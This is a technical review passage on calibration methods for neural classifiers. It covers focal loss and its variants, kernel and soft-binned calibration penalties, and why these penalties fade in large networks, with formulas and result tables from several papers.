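Training with focal loss is the same as adding a confidence-raising map to the network as a last layer, training with a proper loss, and removing the map before use. With two classes and γ = 3, the map turns a confidence of 0.65 into 0.9. The proper loss pulls the mapped probabilities towards the truth on the training data, so the network's raw confidence ends up too low. Networks are usually too confident on new data, so the two errors offset each other.

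The map acts much like temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. For two classes, Komisarenko and Kull found that a temperature given by 1/*T* ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85 reproduces it to within 0.001, which puts *T* at about 0.27 for γ = 3. For three and four classes, their fitted lines give about 0.35 and 0.44, but the match is looser, with errors of up to 8 percentage points at high γ. They reason that networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 and that focal loss builds in a factor of 0.4 to 0.5, so the product is about 1. This assumes that the gap between training and test data is the same for both losses and as wide as on the usual small-image benchmarks.

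### The curvature account

Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, propose that focal loss works by flattening the loss surface, so the loss changes less sharply when the weights change. In one argument, they expand the loss around its best-fitting weights. The second-order term, which measures curvature, includes the factor (1 − *p*)^γ, which shrinks as γ grows. They treat that factor as fixed, although it also depends on the weights.

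In experiments on CIFAR-100 with several kinds of network, the largest curvature of the validation loss fell steadily as γ rose, for every architecture. ECE was lowest at a γ of 3 or 4 for most networks and about 10 for a vision transformer, and it got worse when the curvature fell too far. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer network, adding a direct penalty on curvature to cross-entropy lowered ECE.

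Kimura and Naganuma present the link between curvature and calibration as a conjecture, and the evidence does little to confirm it. If less curvature were enough for good calibration, ECE would not rise again at high γ. Underconfidence, which Komisarenko and Kull's map predicts, explains the rise more simply.

### Choosing γ

On CIFAR-100 with a 50-layer network, Mukhoti and colleagues measured an ECE of 12.9% with γ = 1, 8.6% with γ = 2 and 5.1% with γ = 3. They expected this trend to end at some higher γ. At γ = 7, the factor *g* is already close to zero at a probability of 0.5, so the gradient nearly vanishes while the prediction is still uncertain, and training stalls.

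High values of γ have reduced accuracy less than that suggests. Komisarenko and Kull trained 50-layer networks with γ = 7, and accuracy was lower than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 (93.1% against 95.0%) and CIFAR-100 (76.3% against 77.6%), but a point higher on Tiny-ImageNet. The fitted temperatures were between 0.44 and 0.85, so the networks were underconfident before correction.

Mukhoti and colleagues also let γ depend on the image. Their schedule, FLSD-53, uses γ = 5 when the true class has a probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. They chose these values so that *g* is above 1 when that probability is low and drops below 1 at around 0.2 to 0.25. In practice, the schedule is nearly the same as a constant γ = 3. The two are identical above 0.2, and below it their gradients differ by no more than about 13%.

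### Results on clean data

Mukhoti and colleagues compared focal loss with cross-entropy, label smoothing with a share of 0.05, MMCE, and the Brier score used as a training loss. They tested 11 pairings of a dataset and a network. Four networks were trained on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one on Tiny-ImageNet, and one on each of two text tasks, which were sorting news articles into 20 newsgroups and telling positive from negative film reviews. They chose each temperature from a grid in steps of 0.1 to minimise ECE on held-out data. The table gives ECE with 15 bins for six of the pairings, with the fitted temperatures in brackets.

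| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Label smoothing | Brier loss | FLSD-53 | FLSD-53, scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 50 layers | 4.35% | 1.35% (2.5) | 2.96% | 1.82% | 1.55% | 0.95% (1.1) |
| CIFAR-100, 50 layers | 17.52% | 3.42% (2.1) | 7.81% | 6.52% | 4.50% | 2.00% (1.1) |
| CIFAR-100, 110 layers | 19.05% | 4.43% (2.3) | 11.02% | 7.88% | 8.56% | 4.12% (1.2) |
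| Tiny-ImageNet, 50 layers | 15.32% | 5.48% (1.4) | 15.23% | 4.44% | 1.76% | 1.76% (1.0) |
| Newsgroups | 17.92% | 2.39% (3.4) | 4.79% | 13.58% | 6.92% | 2.19% (1.5) |
| Film reviews | 7.37% | 2.62% (1.8) | 4.84% | 9.01% | 9.19% | 1.83% (0.7) |

Without temperature scaling, focal loss is much better calibrated than cross-entropy on images. Unscaled FLSD-53 beats temperature-scaled cross-entropy in only 3 of the 11 pairings. When both are scaled, FLSD-53 wins all 11, but six of those wins are by less than half a percentage point, which is little on test sets of 10,000 images or fewer. The large wins are on Tiny-ImageNet and three of the four CIFAR-100 networks.

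Accuracy hardly changed. Test error with FLSD-53 was within about 0.6 points of cross-entropy's on CIFAR-10, lower on all four CIFAR-100 networks and on Tiny-ImageNet, and 1.3 points higher on 20 Newsgroups. Mukhoti and colleagues also report better detection of unfamiliar inputs.

Focal loss can lower confidence too far, as it did on the film reviews, a task with only two classes. With a constant γ = 3, the ECE was 16.05%, more than twice that of cross-entropy. The fitted temperature was 0.5, so the network was very underconfident. One would expect this from the two-class table of best outputs.

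The Brier score is a proper loss, yet its results on the image data are close to those of focal loss, with fitted temperatures between 0.9 and 1.2 (see the Brier column). With two classes, its gradient on the logits is the cross-entropy gradient times 4*p*(1 − *p*), which also approaches 0 as *p* approaches 1. Much of the benefit of focal loss may therefore come from this shrinking gradient, which does not require an improper loss.

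Komisarenko and Kull repeated part of the comparison with five random seeds and bins of equal size, applying temperature scaling to every network. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 3.01% for cross-entropy and 1.28% for focal loss with γ = 3. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was 5.57% and 2.21%. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy had a lower ECE than focal loss, 1.03% against 1.48%, and was also more accurate. Focal loss seems to improve on temperature scaling alone on the two harder datasets but not on the easiest.

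They also used their map as a post-hoc correction, fitting it together with a temperature on held-out data. Without retraining, this lowered the cross-entropy network's ECE from 3.01% to 2.13% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.57% to 3.66% on Tiny-ImageNet, but both values were still higher than with focal loss.

### AdaFocal

Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022) found in *AdaFocal* that no single γ suits every level of confidence. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, γ = 4 gave the lowest ECE overall. Among the least confident predictions, γ = 3 still left the network overconfident. Among predictions of middling confidence, γ = 3 was about right, and γ = 4 and 5 made the network underconfident.

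Their method, AdaFocal, gives each confidence bin its own γ and adjusts it after every epoch, using held-out data:

$$\gamma_{\text{new}} = \gamma_{\text{old}}\cdot e^{\,\text{conf} - \text{acc}}$$

Here conf and acc are the average confidence and the accuracy of the held-out predictions in the bin. In a bin with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, γ rises by about 10% per epoch for as long as that gap lasts. Each training image uses the γ of the bin containing its true-class probability. γ cannot rise above 20. If it drops below 0.2, the bin switches to inverse focal loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by (1 + *p*)^|γ| and so pushes confident predictions higher.

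The need for a switch became clear on ImageNet, which Mukhoti and colleagues had not tested on. The table gives the ECE that Ghosh and colleagues reported, averaged over five runs and computed with the same number of predictions in each bin.

| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | FLSD-53 | AdaFocal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 50 layers | 4.24% | 2.11% | 1.63% | 0.66% |
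| CIFAR-100, 50 layers | 17.17% | 3.71% | 5.64% | 1.36% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 50 layers | 7.81% | 3.73% | 2.86% | 2.61% |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 2.93% | 1.50% | 16.77% | 1.87% |
| ImageNet, 110 layers | 1.28% | 1.28% | 18.66% | 1.17% |

On ImageNet, FLSD-53 made calibration far worse. The cross-entropy networks had fitted temperatures of 0.88 and 1.00, so they were not overconfident to begin with. The FLSD-53 networks were underconfident, with fitted temperatures of about 0.7, and their error was about 1.4 points higher. This fits Komisarenko and Kull's explanation that focal loss removes a roughly fixed amount of confidence, so whether it helps depends on how overconfident the network would otherwise be. AdaFocal avoided the problem by switching most of its bins to inverse focal loss, but temperature scaling did about as well.

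On Tiny-ImageNet, a better-trained cross-entropy baseline removed a good part of the focal-loss advantage, which is a reason for caution about baselines. The cross-entropy network of Mukhoti and colleagues misclassified 49.8% of the test images and had a scaled ECE of 5.48%. The one trained by Ghosh and colleagues misclassified 42.9% and had a scaled ECE of 3.73%.

Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce AdaFocal's reported calibration, even though they followed the published settings and wrote to its designers. After temperature scaling, they got an ECE of 2.96% on CIFAR-100 and 1.80% on CIFAR-10, while Ghosh and colleagues had reported 1.36% and 0.44%. Komisarenko and Kull suspect a small difference in the setup, such as the weight decay. In their runs, plain focal loss with γ = 3 was better calibrated than AdaFocal on both datasets.

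### Dual focal loss

Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) object that focal loss depends only on the probability of the true class. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is the same whether the other half is spread evenly over nine classes or sits almost entirely on one rival at 0.49. They add the rival to the weight:

$$L_{DFL} = -(1 - p_y + p_j)^{\gamma}\,\ln p_y$$

Here p_y is the probability of the true class and p_j is the largest probability below it. With γ = 3, focal loss gives both cases a weight of 0.125. Dual focal loss gives 0.17 to the image whose other classes all have low probabilities, and 0.97 to the image whose second class is almost as probable as the true one. Because the weight is always higher than in focal loss, training keeps widening the gap between p_y and p_j for longer, which is meant to correct the underconfidence. When the network misclassifies an image, however, the formula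 leaves out the predicted class, because that class is more probable than the true one.

For a 50-layer network without temperature scaling, Tao and colleagues report that dual focal loss gave an ECE of 0.46% on CIFAR-10, 1.08% on CIFAR-100 and 1.50% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 1.55%, 4.50% and 1.76% for FLSD-53. With dual focal loss, the best temperature was 1.0 in all ten of their pairings of dataset and network, and test error was lower than with FLSD-53 in most of them. Compared with AdaFocal's published results, dual focal loss had a lower ECE in four of eight pairings and a higher ECE in the other four.

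All of these runs used one random seed, and most of the differences from AdaFocal are under half a percentage point. Part of the gain may also come from a larger weight. With a constant 0.1 in place of the rival class's probability, ECE on CIFAR-10 fell from 1.55% to 1.15%, though with 0.2 it rose to 2.10%.

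## How do penalties on calibration error itself work, and why do they fade in large networks?

Label smoothing and focal loss lower confidence whether or not it is too high, which is how focal loss came to harm calibration on ImageNet. A calibration penalty estimates the gap between confidence and accuracy in each training batch (the small group of examples used for one update of the weights) and adds it to the loss:

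$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda\cdot(\text{estimated calibration error of the batch})$$

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. ECE is a poor estimate of calibration error to train on because it jumps whenever a prediction's confidence crosses a bin boundary. The penalties in this section smooth out those jumps in different ways.

### Maximum mean calibration error

Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, built their penalty from each prediction's residual, *c* − *r*, where *c* is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *r* is its confidence. At 0.9 confidence, a right prediction has a residual of 0.1 and a wrong one has −0.9. In a calibrated network, the residuals average zero at every level of confidence.

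To check this without bins, the penalty compares predictions in pairs. A kernel *k* gives each pair a weight that is 1 if the two confidences are equal and shrinks as they move apart. Kumar and colleagues used the Laplace kernel with a width of 0.4:

$$k(r,r') = \exp\left(-\frac{|r-r'|}{0.4}\right)$$

For a batch of *m* predictions, the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) is the square root of

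$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-r_i)(c_j-r_j)\,k(r_i,r_j)$$

Suppose a batch has two predictions, both with confidence 0.9, one right and one wrong. All the kernel weights are 1, so the sum is 0.1² + 0.9² − 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.64. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives 0.4, which is the gap between the confidence of 0.9 and the accuracy of 0.5.

The gradient of MMCE with respect to each of the two confidences is 0.5, so training lowers both, although one of the predictions is right. The penalty moves predictions of similar confidence together. The gradient passes only through the confidences, because *c* depends on which class has the highest probability and so changes in jumps.

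Over the whole data distribution, MMCE has an equivalent definition:

$$\text{MMCE} = \sup_{\|f\|\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-r)\,f(r)\bigr]$$

The function *f* assigns a weight to each level of confidence, and the supremum is the largest value of the miscalibration over all allowed weightings. The kernel determines which functions are allowed. Kumar and colleagues proved that if the kernel is universal, meaning that its functions can approximate any continuous function, MMCE is zero only when the network is calibrated. With the Laplace kernel, MMCE never exceeds the exact ECE.

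Like ECE, MMCE can be zero for a useless model, so the penalty must be used with cross-entropy. Small batches make MMCE noisy. If a calibrated network makes 100 predictions at 0.8, chance alone gives an average MMCE of about 0.03.

### Why the kernel matters

Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2021), in *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification*, point out that kernel measures avoid estimating the accuracy at each level of confidence, which is the source of ECE's bias. They list both the Gaussian and the Laplace kernel as kernels whose measure is zero only at calibration. This property does not determine how large the measure is for a somewhat miscalibrated network.

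Błasiok and colleagues define a model's distance from calibration as the smallest average change to its predictions that would make it perfectly calibrated. They call a calibration measure consistent if constant multiples of powers of that distance bound it above and below. The Laplace kernel gives a consistent measure, but the Gaussian kernel does not.

The Gaussian kernel is flat near zero, so it barely distinguishes neighbouring confidences, and opposite errors at those confidences nearly cancel. Suppose a quarter of a network's predictions have confidence 0.6 and are right 70% of the time, half have confidence 0.7 and are right 60% of the time, and the last quarter have confidence 0.8 and are right 90% of the time. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1 at every level. With unlimited data and a kernel width of 0.4, the MMCE is 0.025 with the Laplace kernel and 0.0026 with the Gaussian.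 As more levels are added, alternating between underconfidence and overconfidence, the Gaussian value shrinks much faster than the Laplace value.

The Laplace kernel also avoids the jumps of binned ECE. In the two-input example of Błasiok and colleagues, suppose the model gives label 1 a probability of 0.49 on one input and 0.51 on the other. The binned ECE is 0 or 0.49 depending on the number of bins, while the Laplace measure with width 0.4 is 0.08. Even 0.08 is somewhat high, since changing each prediction by 0.01 would make the model perfectly calibrated.

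A kernel width of 0.4 is large for a modern network, whose confidences mostly lie between 0.9 and 1. Any two predictions in that range have a kernel weight of at least 0.78. MMCE is then close to the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and it gives little information about where in the range the errors are.

### The weighted version

Networks make fewer mistakes on training data than on test data, so training batches contain few wrong predictions. Kumar and colleagues got better results by giving the right and the wrong predictions equal total weight. For a batch of *m* predictions of which *n* are right (their prose swaps the two letters, but their formula uses them this way), the weighted penalty is the square root of

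$$\text{MMCE}_w^2 = \sum_{\text{both wrong}}\frac{r_i r_j k_{ij}}{(m-n)^2} + \sum_{\text{both right}}\frac{(1-r_i)(1-r_j)k_{ij}}{n^2} - 2\sum_{i\text{ right},\,j\text{ wrong}}\frac{(1-r_i)\,r_j k_{ij}}{n(m-n)}$$

where k_ij is short for *k*(r_i, r_j).

After reweighting, MMCE is no longer zero whenever predictions are perfectly calibrated, which was the property that justified it. If every prediction in a batch has the same confidence *r*, the weighted value is |2*r* − 1|, whatever the accuracy. Ten predictions at 0.9 with nine right are perfectly calibrated and have an unweighted MMCE of 0, but a weighted one of 0.8. The weighted penalty is low when the wrong predictions have low confidence and the right ones high confidence, or when all of them are near 0.5. In practice it pushes confidence down whenever a batch contains a confident mistake.

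### The 2018 results

Kumar and colleagues tested MMCE on images, text and movement data from phones, and measured ECE with 20 bins. The table gives some of their results. "Scaled" means with temperature scaling.

| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Unweighted MMCE | Weighted MMCE | Weighted MMCE, scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 50 layers | 4.3% | 0.9% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
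| CIFAR-100, wide 28-layer network | 15.0% | 2.5% | 10.4% | 8.9% | 2.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 16.5% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| IMDB film reviews | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Phone movement data | 7.6% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 5.9% | 3.7% |

Weighted MMCE gave better calibration than plain cross-entropy in all 11 pairings of dataset and network. Accuracy mostly stayed within a point of the baseline, and training took at most 10% longer per epoch. Without temperature scaling, however, weighted MMCE beat temperature-scaled cross-entropy in only three of the ten pairings where the two can be compared. The unweighted penalty, which is the version the theory supports, improved calibration much less on CIFAR-10 and the text tasks.

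MMCE's largest gain over temperature scaling, on 20 Newsgroups, is doubtful. Temperature scaling barely helped on that task in 2018, but it removed most of the ECE when Mukhoti and colleagues later applied it to a cross-entropy network. The entropy penalty also beat MMCE there, with an ECE of 2.3% against 6.5%.

Kumar and colleagues put more weight on how many predictions had a confidence above 0.99 and how accurate those were. On CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network, plain cross-entropy gave 89% of test images a confidence above 0.99, and 97.7% of those predictions were right. Temperature scaling left 40% of the images above 0.99, with an accuracy of 99.6%, and MMCE left 72%, with an accuracy of 99.7%. They argued that a hospital screening patients with the network would want as many accurate, high-confidence predictions as possible.

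### Soft-binned ECE

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), kept the bins and blurred their edges. Each prediction belongs partly to every bin. For bins with centres ξ_j, the share of a prediction at confidence *r* that goes to bin *j* is

$$u_j(r) = \frac{e^{-(r-\xi_j)^2/T}}{\sum_l e^{-(r-\xi_l)^2/T}}$$

where *T* sets the softness and has nothing to do with the temperature in temperature scaling. With 15 bins and *T* = 0.01, a prediction at 0.9 puts 40% of its weight in its own bin, 26% in each neighbouring bin and the rest further off. With *T* = 0.0001 the bins are practically hard again.

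The size, accuracy and confidence of a bin become weighted sums over all *N* predictions:

$$S_j=\sum_i u_j(r_i),\qquad A_j=\frac{1}{S_j}\sum_i u_j(r_i)\,c_i,\qquad C_j=\frac{1}{S_j}\sum_i u_j(r_i)\,r_i$$

and soft-binned ECE is

$$\text{SB-ECE} = \Bigl(\sum_j \frac{S_j}{N}\,|A_j-C_j|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1 and hard bins, this is ordinary ECE. For training, Karandikar and colleagues used a variant that compares each bin's accuracy with the individual confidences rather than their average. Both variants give 0.4 for the batch of two predictions at 0.9, as does MMCE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the bin shares serve the same purpose as the kernel in MMCE.

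*Meta-Calibration* (2021) proposes an alternative, differentiable ECE, which also smooths the jump in *c* when the predicted class changes. Differentiable ECE tracked ordinary ECE more closely than soft-binned ECE did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Accuracy versus uncertainty

The accuracy-versus-uncertainty loss (AvUC) came from Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*. It sorts the predictions in a batch by whether they are right and by whether their entropy *u* is below a threshold, which makes them "certain". Each prediction then adds an amount to the total for its cell, where *p* is its confidence:

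| | Certain | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | n_AC: *p*(1 − tanh *u*) | n_AU: *p* tanh *u* |
| Wrong | n_IC: (1 − *p*)(1 − tanh *u*) | n_IU: (1 − *p*) tanh *u* |

The loss is

$$L_{AvUC} = \ln\left(1+\frac{n_{AU}+n_{IC}}{n_{AC}+n_{IU}}\right)$$

Krishnan and Tickoo's accuracy versus uncertainty calibration loss falls when right predictions are certain and wrong ones are uncertain. This goal differs from calibration, because a calibrated network that is right on nine of ten predictions made with 0.9 confidence still has a positive loss. Krishnan and Tickoo first trained for a few epochs without the penalty, then used the average entropies of right and wrong predictions to set the threshold between certain and uncertain. They applied the loss to networks that learn a distribution over their weights.

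Karandikar and colleagues found that AvUC made calibration worse in ordinary networks, and they traced this to the factor 1 − *p*. A simple calculation supports their explanation. In a two-class batch with one right and one wrong prediction, both with confidence 0.9 and both counted as certain, the loss is 0.105. Raising the wrong prediction's confidence to 0.99 lowers the loss to 0.015, so the loss rewards greater confidence in a mistake.

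Their replacement, soft AvUC, drops the factors *p* and 1 − *p*. It uses a smooth degree of uncertainty in place of the threshold:

$$t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{h(1-\kappa)}{(1-h)\kappa}\right)$$

σ is the logistic function, *h* is the entropy divided by its maximum, κ is the soft threshold and *T* is its softness. Each correct prediction adds (1 − *t*)(1 − tanh *u*) to n_AC and *t* tanh *u* to n_AU. Each wrong prediction adds the same two expressions to n_IC and n_IU. With κ = 0.5 and *T* = 0.1, the loss for the batch of two is 0.69, and it rises to 1.07 when the confidence of the wrong prediction moves to 0.99.

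### MDCA

Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, proposed a penalty that looks at all *K* classes and needs neither bins nor a kernel. MDCA (multi-class difference in confidence and accuracy) compares the average probability of each class in a batch of *m* examples with the share of examples that belong to it:

$$L_{MDCA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_{ik}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_{ik}\Bigr|$$

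where p_ik is the probability of class *k* for example *i* and y_ik is 1 if that is the true class. If a two-class network calls both images in a batch cats at 0.9 and one is a dog, the penalty is 0.4 again. But suppose it calls the cat a dog and the dog a cat, both at 0.9. The average probability of each class is 0.5, as is its share of the batch, so MDCA is 0 although both predictions are confidently wrong. Averaging over the batch discards the link between an example's confidence and its correctness.

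### How the penalties compare on clean data

Karandikar and colleagues compared MMCE, soft-binned ECE and soft AvUC, each added to cross-entropy or focal loss. They averaged ten runs per loss, using a wide 28-layer network on the CIFAR sets and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They calculated ECE by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy and using bins of equal size, so their figures are not comparable with those in the other tables. The second figure in each cell is the ECE after temperature scaling.

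| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 5.59% / 1.95% | 9.10% / 5.36% | 3.81% / 2.17% |
| Cross-entropy + MMCE | 1.55% / 1.09% | 4.77% / 4.06% | 3.12% / 2.18% |
| Cross-entropy + soft-binned ECE | | | 3.11% / 1.92% |
| Cross-entropy + soft AvUC | | | 2.26% / 2.02% |
| Focal loss | 5.45% / 2.69% | 4.66% / 6.47% | |
| Focal loss + soft-binned ECE | 1.19% / 2.08% | 2.30% / 5.16% | |
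| Focal loss + soft AvUC | 1.58% / 1.34% | 1.57% / 4.15% | |

On CIFAR-100 the penalties clearly beat scaled cross-entropy. On ImageNet none of them beat it without scaling, and with scaling the best one was ahead by a quarter of a percentage point. The table lists the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept accuracy close to the best, which may favour losses with more settings to tune. *ESD* (2023) makes the related criticism that MMCE needs a kernel width, soft-binned ECE needs a number of bins and a softness, and soft AvUC needs a threshold and a softness.

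Dawood, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty aware training to improve deep learning model calibration*, used AvUC and soft-binned ECE as baselines on two heart-scan tasks. A simpler method that gives more weight in the loss to confident mistakes had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy on both tasks. The ranking of the methods changed with the calibration measure.

### Why the penalty fades

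All these penalties measure calibration on training examples. Suppose a network classifies all 100 images in a training batch correctly, with a confidence of 0.999 on each. Its MMCE is 0.001, and the only way to reduce it further is to raise confidence. The same network might be overconfident on test images, with 95% accuracy at an average confidence of 0.99, but the penalty doesn't include test images.

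The weighted form of MMCE has the same problem. With no wrong predictions in the batch, only the term for pairs of right predictions remains, and it also falls as confidence rises. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that at 100% training accuracy MMCE pushes the model in the same direction as cross-entropy and can't prevent overfitting. Soft-binned ECE, AvUC and MDCA have the same weakness, because the bin accuracies in soft-binned ECE are all 1, the AvUC cells for wrong predictions are empty, and the average probabilities in MDCA match the class shares.

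The problem begins before the network has memorised its training set. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the test error in calibration into two parts:

$$\text{TestECE} \;\le\; \text{TrainECE} + |\text{TestECE}-\text{TrainECE}|$$

"The Calibration Generalization Gap" reports that networks trained with cross-entropy had a training ECE near zero throughout training, even while they still misclassified many training images. Nearly all the test miscalibration came from the difference between test and training ECE, which was never larger than the gap between test error and training error.

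Carrell and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on 10,000 synthetic images of cars and trucks. After 608 batches the test error was still high, but the network was well calibrated on both training and test images. By batch 992 it made most test predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or above. By batch 4,032 the training error and training ECE were approaching zero, and the test ECE was close to the test error. This is expected because a network with confidence 1 on every image has an ECE equal to its error rate. A network trained on fresh images in every epoch kept a low test ECE throughout. Across six families of network and in a ten-class version of the task, the gap between training and test ECE was again bounded by the gap between training and test error.

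They present both findings as regularities with exceptions. The networks were trained on synthetic images without data augmentation, and calibration was measured with binned ECE. If the findings hold more widely, a penalty that accurately measures calibration error on the training set has little to correct at any stage of training, which would explain why the unweighted MMCE had so little effect. The weighted version may work better because it penalises confident mistakes even when the batch is calibrated. It can do that only while the network still makes mistakes on the training set, and large networks eventually make none there.

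### Computing the penalty on held-out data

One remedy is to measure miscalibration on data the network has not fitted. AdaFocal does this by adjusting γ from held-out predictions. *Meta-Calibration* uses differentiable ECE on held-out data to learn how much label smoothing to apply, while the weights are still trained on the training set. The penalty's gradient updates the smoothing settings rather than the weights directly, so the network has less opportunity to memorise the held-out examples. Karandikar and colleagues report that a procedure they call interleaved training also keeps their penalties useful when a network is perfectly accurate and calibrated on its training set.

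Another option is to leave the weights alone and use the penalty to fit a correction after training. Karandikar and colleagues chose the temperature by minimising soft-binned ECE instead of cross-entropy on held-out data, and usually got better calibration than with ordinary temperature scaling. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) also fits its correction with a smoothed ECE, using 15 soft bins. It argues that hard-binned ECE is stable but biased, that losses computed on single predictions are unbiased but noisy, and that soft bins are a compromise for small held-out sets. When the penalty is used only after training, it is no longer a reason to change the training loss.

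Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022, *Calibrated Selective Classification*) reintroduced the missing errors by perturbing copies of the training images. They kept the classifier fixed and used a form of MMCE, computed on these copies, to train a second network to decide when to withhold the classifier's confidence. Calibration error on the accepted predictions, summed over different acceptance rates, was 18–25% lower than with simple confidence cut-offs.

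### A guarantee for L2-regularised training

Some training without any calibration penalty provably gives small calibration error. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, consider models that minimise the average loss on *n* training examples plus λ times the squared norm of the model. They use smooth calibration error, which resembles the supremum form of MMCE:

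$$\text{smCE} = \sup_{h}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\bigr]$$

Here *f*(*X*) is the predicted probability of label 1, *Y* is the label, and *h* ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 that change no faster than their input. For squared loss, they prove that on the training set

$$\text{smCE}_{\text{train}} \le \sqrt{\lambda + \text{err}}$$

where err is how far the training objective is from its minimum. With λ = 0.01 and exact training, the error is at most 0.1. On new data from the same distribution the bound has two more terms. One is six times the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of models can fit random labels, and the other shrinks as 1/√*n*.

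The proof assumes that adding a smooth function of a model's output gives another model in the same class. If such a correction could lower the loss, training would have found it. The result covers two-class problems, and Fujisawa and Futami give a similar one for cross-entropy. Kernel regression with the Laplace kernel meets the proof's assumption when the input is a single number, as when recalibrating another model's scores. The assumption fails with several input variables or with a Gaussian kernel, and for those cases Fujisawa and Futami prove a weaker bound that shrinks more slowly with more data.

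This guarantee is too loose to be useful for deep networks. A network that can memorise random labels has a Rademacher complexity of about 1/2, so the bound would be about 3 on a quantity that can't exceed 1.

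## Do these losses do more than lower confidence everywhere?

Label smoothing and focal loss don't measure miscalibration. Calibration penalties do, but there is little of it in the training data. All these methods may therefore do well on clean data simply because they lower the network's confidence on every input. Ordinary training makes a network overconfident, so this brings its average confidence close to its accuracy. If that is all they do, dividing the logits by one number after training achieves the same result with less computation.

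### An invented example

The numbers in this table are made up. Two networks have the same accuracy, and one of them learned from smoothed labels.

| Test data | Accuracy | Mean confidence, cross-entropy | Mean confidence, label smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 95% | 98% (3 points over) | 90% (5 points under) |
| Corrupted | 60% | 85% (25 points over) | 75% (15 points over) |

The network trained with label smoothing is better calibrated on corrupted images and worse calibrated on clean ones. If a network is overconfident by *g* points, lowering its average confidence by *d* points narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy whenever *d* is less than 2*g*. A uniform reduction therefore helps when overconfidence is large, as it becomes under corruption.

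The network trained with label smoothing has not learned which inputs are hard. Corrupting the images lowers both networks' accuracy by 35 points, but confidence falls by only 13 points with cross-entropy and 15 with label smoothing. To be well calibrated on both clean and corrupted images, a network's confidence would also have to fall by 35 points, on the images where accuracy falls.

Dividing the cross-entropy network's logits by a temperature can give confidence similar to the smoothed network's. Suppose for simplicity that there are two classes and that all images in a set get the same confidence. A temperature of 1.6 then gives a confidence of 92% on clean images and 75% on corrupted ones, which is slightly better than smoothing and needs no retraining. But fitting the temperature on clean data gives 1.3, which leaves the network 19 points overconfident on corrupted images.

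### What a temperature cannot change

Suppose half the test images are clean and half corrupted, and two networks each classify 95% of the clean images and 60% of the corrupted ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 77.5%. If the first network gives every image a confidence of 0.775 and the second gives clean images 0.95 and corrupted ones 0.60, both have an ECE of 0. With two classes, their Brier scores are 0.35 and 0.29, and a user can tell which answers to distrust only from the second network's confidence scores.

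*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits a classifier's error into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is what remains once the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and it depends on how well the network separates easy inputs from hard ones. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of post-hoc methods, points out that a one-to-one correction of the probabilities, such as temperature scaling, leaves refinement error unchanged.

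A training loss can therefore beat cross-entropy plus temperature scaling either by lowering the refinement error or by leaving a calibration error that a single temperature corrects better. A loss that only lowers confidence uniformly does neither.

### Regularised networks gain little from temperature scaling

Wang, Feng and Zhang tested this suspicion in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers, sorted by digit), and a small text network on 20 Newsgroups. They compared cross-entropy with label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the summed absolute values of the logits to the loss. For each of the last three, they tried five strengths and kept the one with the lowest ECE on the test data.

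The table gives the average ECE over five runs, before and after temperature scaling, with the fitted temperature in brackets.

| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 3.03% → 0.72% (1.82) | 1.84% → 1.35% (1.11) | 1.85% → 1.22% (1.12) | 1.01% → 0.80% (1.10) |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% → 0.95% (2.51) | 2.72% → 2.54% (0.96) | 2.93% → 2.71% (0.95) | 3.00% → 1.39% (0.76) |
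| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% → 1.35% (2.19) | 2.27% → 1.37% (1.04) | 8.07% → 3.92% (1.24) | 2.34% → 2.14% (0.97) |
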